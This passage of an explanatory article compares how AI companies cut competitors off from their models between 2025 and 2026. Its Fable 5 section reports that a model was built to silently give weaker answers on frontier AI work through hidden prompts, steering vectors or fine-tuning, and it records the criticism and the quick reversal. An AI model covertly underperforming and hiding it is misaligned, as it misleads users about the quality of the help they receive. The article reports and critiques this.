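Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, called it odd to have OpenAI as a customer weeks before the company publicly accused OpenAI of a breach. His remark also complicates Anthropic's account of the OpenAI cut-off, because Anthropic was selling Claude to OpenAI that summer. He may have been thinking of a larger arrangement, in which OpenAI would resell Claude to Windsurf's users. The remark doesn't make the accusation false, but it suggests that OpenAI's use of Claude Code was not Anthropic's only reason for wanting to stop selling to OpenAI.

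Nobody accused Windsurf of breaking its contract. OpenAI did not own Windsurf at the time, and its deal to buy the company collapsed in July 2025. The collapse removed the main reason Kaplan had given, and VentureBeat reported that Windsurf restored direct access for its paying users weeks after the cut-off.

### xAI, January 2026

xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok models, lost Claude in early January 2026. Its engineers had been using Claude inside Cursor, a code editor that, like Windsurf, offers several companies' models. Kylie Robison, a technology reporter, published parts of a memo to staff from xAI's co-founder Tony Wu. Wu wrote that many of them had probably already discovered that Anthropic's models were not responding in Cursor, so they apparently had no warning.

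According to Cursor, Wu continued, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". The explanation had passed from Anthropic to Cursor to Wu before it reached the staff, so it may have changed along the way. If this account is accurate, Anthropic was now cutting off major competitors regardless of how they used Claude, which goes further than the competing-product clause.

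VentureBeat's sources instead described the block as enforcement of Anthropic's commercial terms, and the article said that Anthropic had stopped rivals from using Claude to train competing systems. The published parts of Wu's memo show only that xAI's staff wrote code with Claude, as OpenAI's staff allegedly had, and do not mention training.

Anthropic's contract in this case was with Cursor, whose customers included xAI's engineers. But the clause also forbids Anthropic's customers from helping anyone else build a competing product, so Anthropic could press Cursor to block xAI without an agreement with xAI.

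Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reported that Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding products and models. In July xAI's successor and Cursor released Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). It's impossible to tell whether the cut-off hastened the release, because any AI company would have wanted a strong coding model by then.

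### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it moved enforcement into the model. It disclosed in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safeguards, that Fable 5 would give weaker help with frontier AI development (work on the most advanced models) without telling the user.

Fable 5 already had classifiers that screened requests. If one detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development, such as questions about designing AI chips or about software that spreads a model's training over many machines. But Anthropic would deliberately make Fable 5 less effective on those requests.

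Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the three methods Anthropic listed. "Prompt modification" means changing the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction the user cannot see. "Steering vectors" are sets of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. "Parameter-efficient fine-tuning" retrains only a small part of the model. With any of these, an engineer who asked how to speed up training software might get a plausible suggestion that was not the best Fable 5 could offer, and would have no easy way to tell.

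Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits could still affect a large share of requests from those few customers. If the affected organisations each sent an average number of requests, they would together send less than 0.1% of all traffic, so roughly 30% or more of their requests would get weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower that share.

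Anthropic's main argument was about safety. Recent models could speed up the development of their successors, and the company worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and said the new limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic can suspend a customer only if it knows who the customer is, but limits inside the model also apply to a competitor that uses a false name or goes through an intermediary.

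The critics objected most to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Willison, a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

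Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, noted that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would have more power over everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the limits would hamper research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

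Neyshabur's complaint overstates the policy's scope, since Anthropic aimed the limits at building frontier models and expected most coding to be unaffected. But a biologist who trains a large model on many machines does some of the same work as an AI company, and might have received worse answers without knowing. Howard's objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic's argument depends on its safeguards being better than its competitors', and any competitor could claim the same. Both safety and commercial interest favored the policy, so outsiders cannot tell from it which mattered more to Anthropic.

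The best argument for secrecy is that people who can see a block can reword their request until the notice disappears. But distillers have just as much reason to evade safeguards, and Anthropic had made its safeguards against distillation visible. Because of the secrecy, a competitor testing Fable 5's skill at AI engineering could also have measured the weakened version without knowing it. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 promise to keep giving OpenAI access to Claude for benchmarking.

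Anthropic gave way within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The limits remained, but Fable 5 would now tell users when it was refusing a request or passing it to a less capable model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. The critics were reacting to a passage in the system card, so Engadget was wrong to write that Anthropic had left the restriction out of the model's documentation. Anthropic warned that the classifiers might block more innocent requests while it refined them. Lambert welcomed the change but thought Anthropic had not fully restored trust.

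### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company "cannot be confident" SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) said xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok.

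Nobody accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. IDC worried that SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, might distill them. A busy code editor collects a huge, orderly set of answers to programming problems, which would be valuable training data for Grok. Musk's admission made that worry reasonable.

OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the most its contract allowed. The contract let it cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. Since 12 November was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, the limit was probably 90 days. During the notice period, Cursor would keep the models it had but get no new ones, including OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. Developers could continue to use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys.

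Musk responded, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic. European law would have been little help to Cursor, according to The Next Web, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a supplier but not those the supplier cuts off.

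The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirmed the reversal.

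In 2025 OpenAI called its loss of access to Claude disappointing and contrasted it with the openness of its own API. A year later it was prepared to cut off a customer, Cursor, on less direct grounds. Anthropic had alleged that OpenAI's own staff broke Anthropic's terms, whereas OpenAI cited the past conduct of companies that had since come to share an owner with Cursor. OpenAI's 2025 and later positions are only just compatible, because it had defended evaluating competitors' models, and its notice to SpaceX ended a supply contract without forbidding such tests. OpenAI also gave Cursor far more public warning than Anthropic is known to have given OpenAI.

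Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to provide more computing capacity for Claude in the editor. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a log of changes to the editor's documentation, recorded the arrival of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic was therefore providing its newest models to an editor owned by the maker of Grok, eight months after it had reportedly cut off Grok's developers under a policy covering all major competitors. Neither company appears to have said whether those developers regained access to Claude.

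This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, which lost most of its supply of Claude only because OpenAI was expected to buy it. IDC suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing capacity. That is a guess, but it fits Kaplan's 2025 explanation. Windsurf used capacity that Anthropic was short of, while SpaceX could provide more. Anthropic also had a chance to win over users OpenAI was about to stop serving.

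### How the cases differ

| Case | Grounds | Who was affected | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Expected purchase by OpenAI | An intermediary and its users | Less than a week | Direct access for paying users weeks later |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Alleged breach by its own staff | A direct customer | None publicly known | Promised exception for testing |
| xAI, January 2026 | Competitor status, by Wu's account | A competitor's staff, through an intermediary | Apparently none | No known restoration |
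| Fable 5, June 2026 | Type of request | Anyone developing frontier AI | System card only, no notice with the answer | Visible limits after about a day |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Feared breach by its new owner | An intermediary and its users | 76 days | New agreement, no cut-off |

OpenAI appears to be the only company in the table whose supplier publicly accused it of breaking their contract. In principle, a customer in that position can stop the offending use and ask for its access back. Windsurf couldn't do this because it had no offending use to stop. Cursor was also in trouble because of its owner, SpaceX, but SpaceX could offer promises about outputs, which OpenAI eventually accepted.

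Advance notice made the two companies' agreement possible. They took 96 days to reach it, longer than the 76 days OpenAI had first allowed. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, in which it could do little more than find other capacity and warn its users.

When customers reach a model through an intermediary, the supplier may not know who is sending a request, and cutting off the whole service punishes thousands of programmers who have nothing to do with the dispute. This problem did not arise with OpenAI, which had a direct account. Since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has required its approval for services that give users direct access to its models, and expects them to investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). That makes the intermediary responsible for part of the enforcement, much as Anthropic had apparently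 relied on Cursor to shut out xAI.

The main difference between Fable 5's original limits and an ordinary cut-off was that the people affected could not see the limits. Windsurf complained publicly and promoted Gemini, Wu told xAI's staff to build their own tools, and Cursor negotiated. A developer who received a weakened answer from Fable 5 would have had no reason to do any of this, and might have spent days looking for the fault in their own code.
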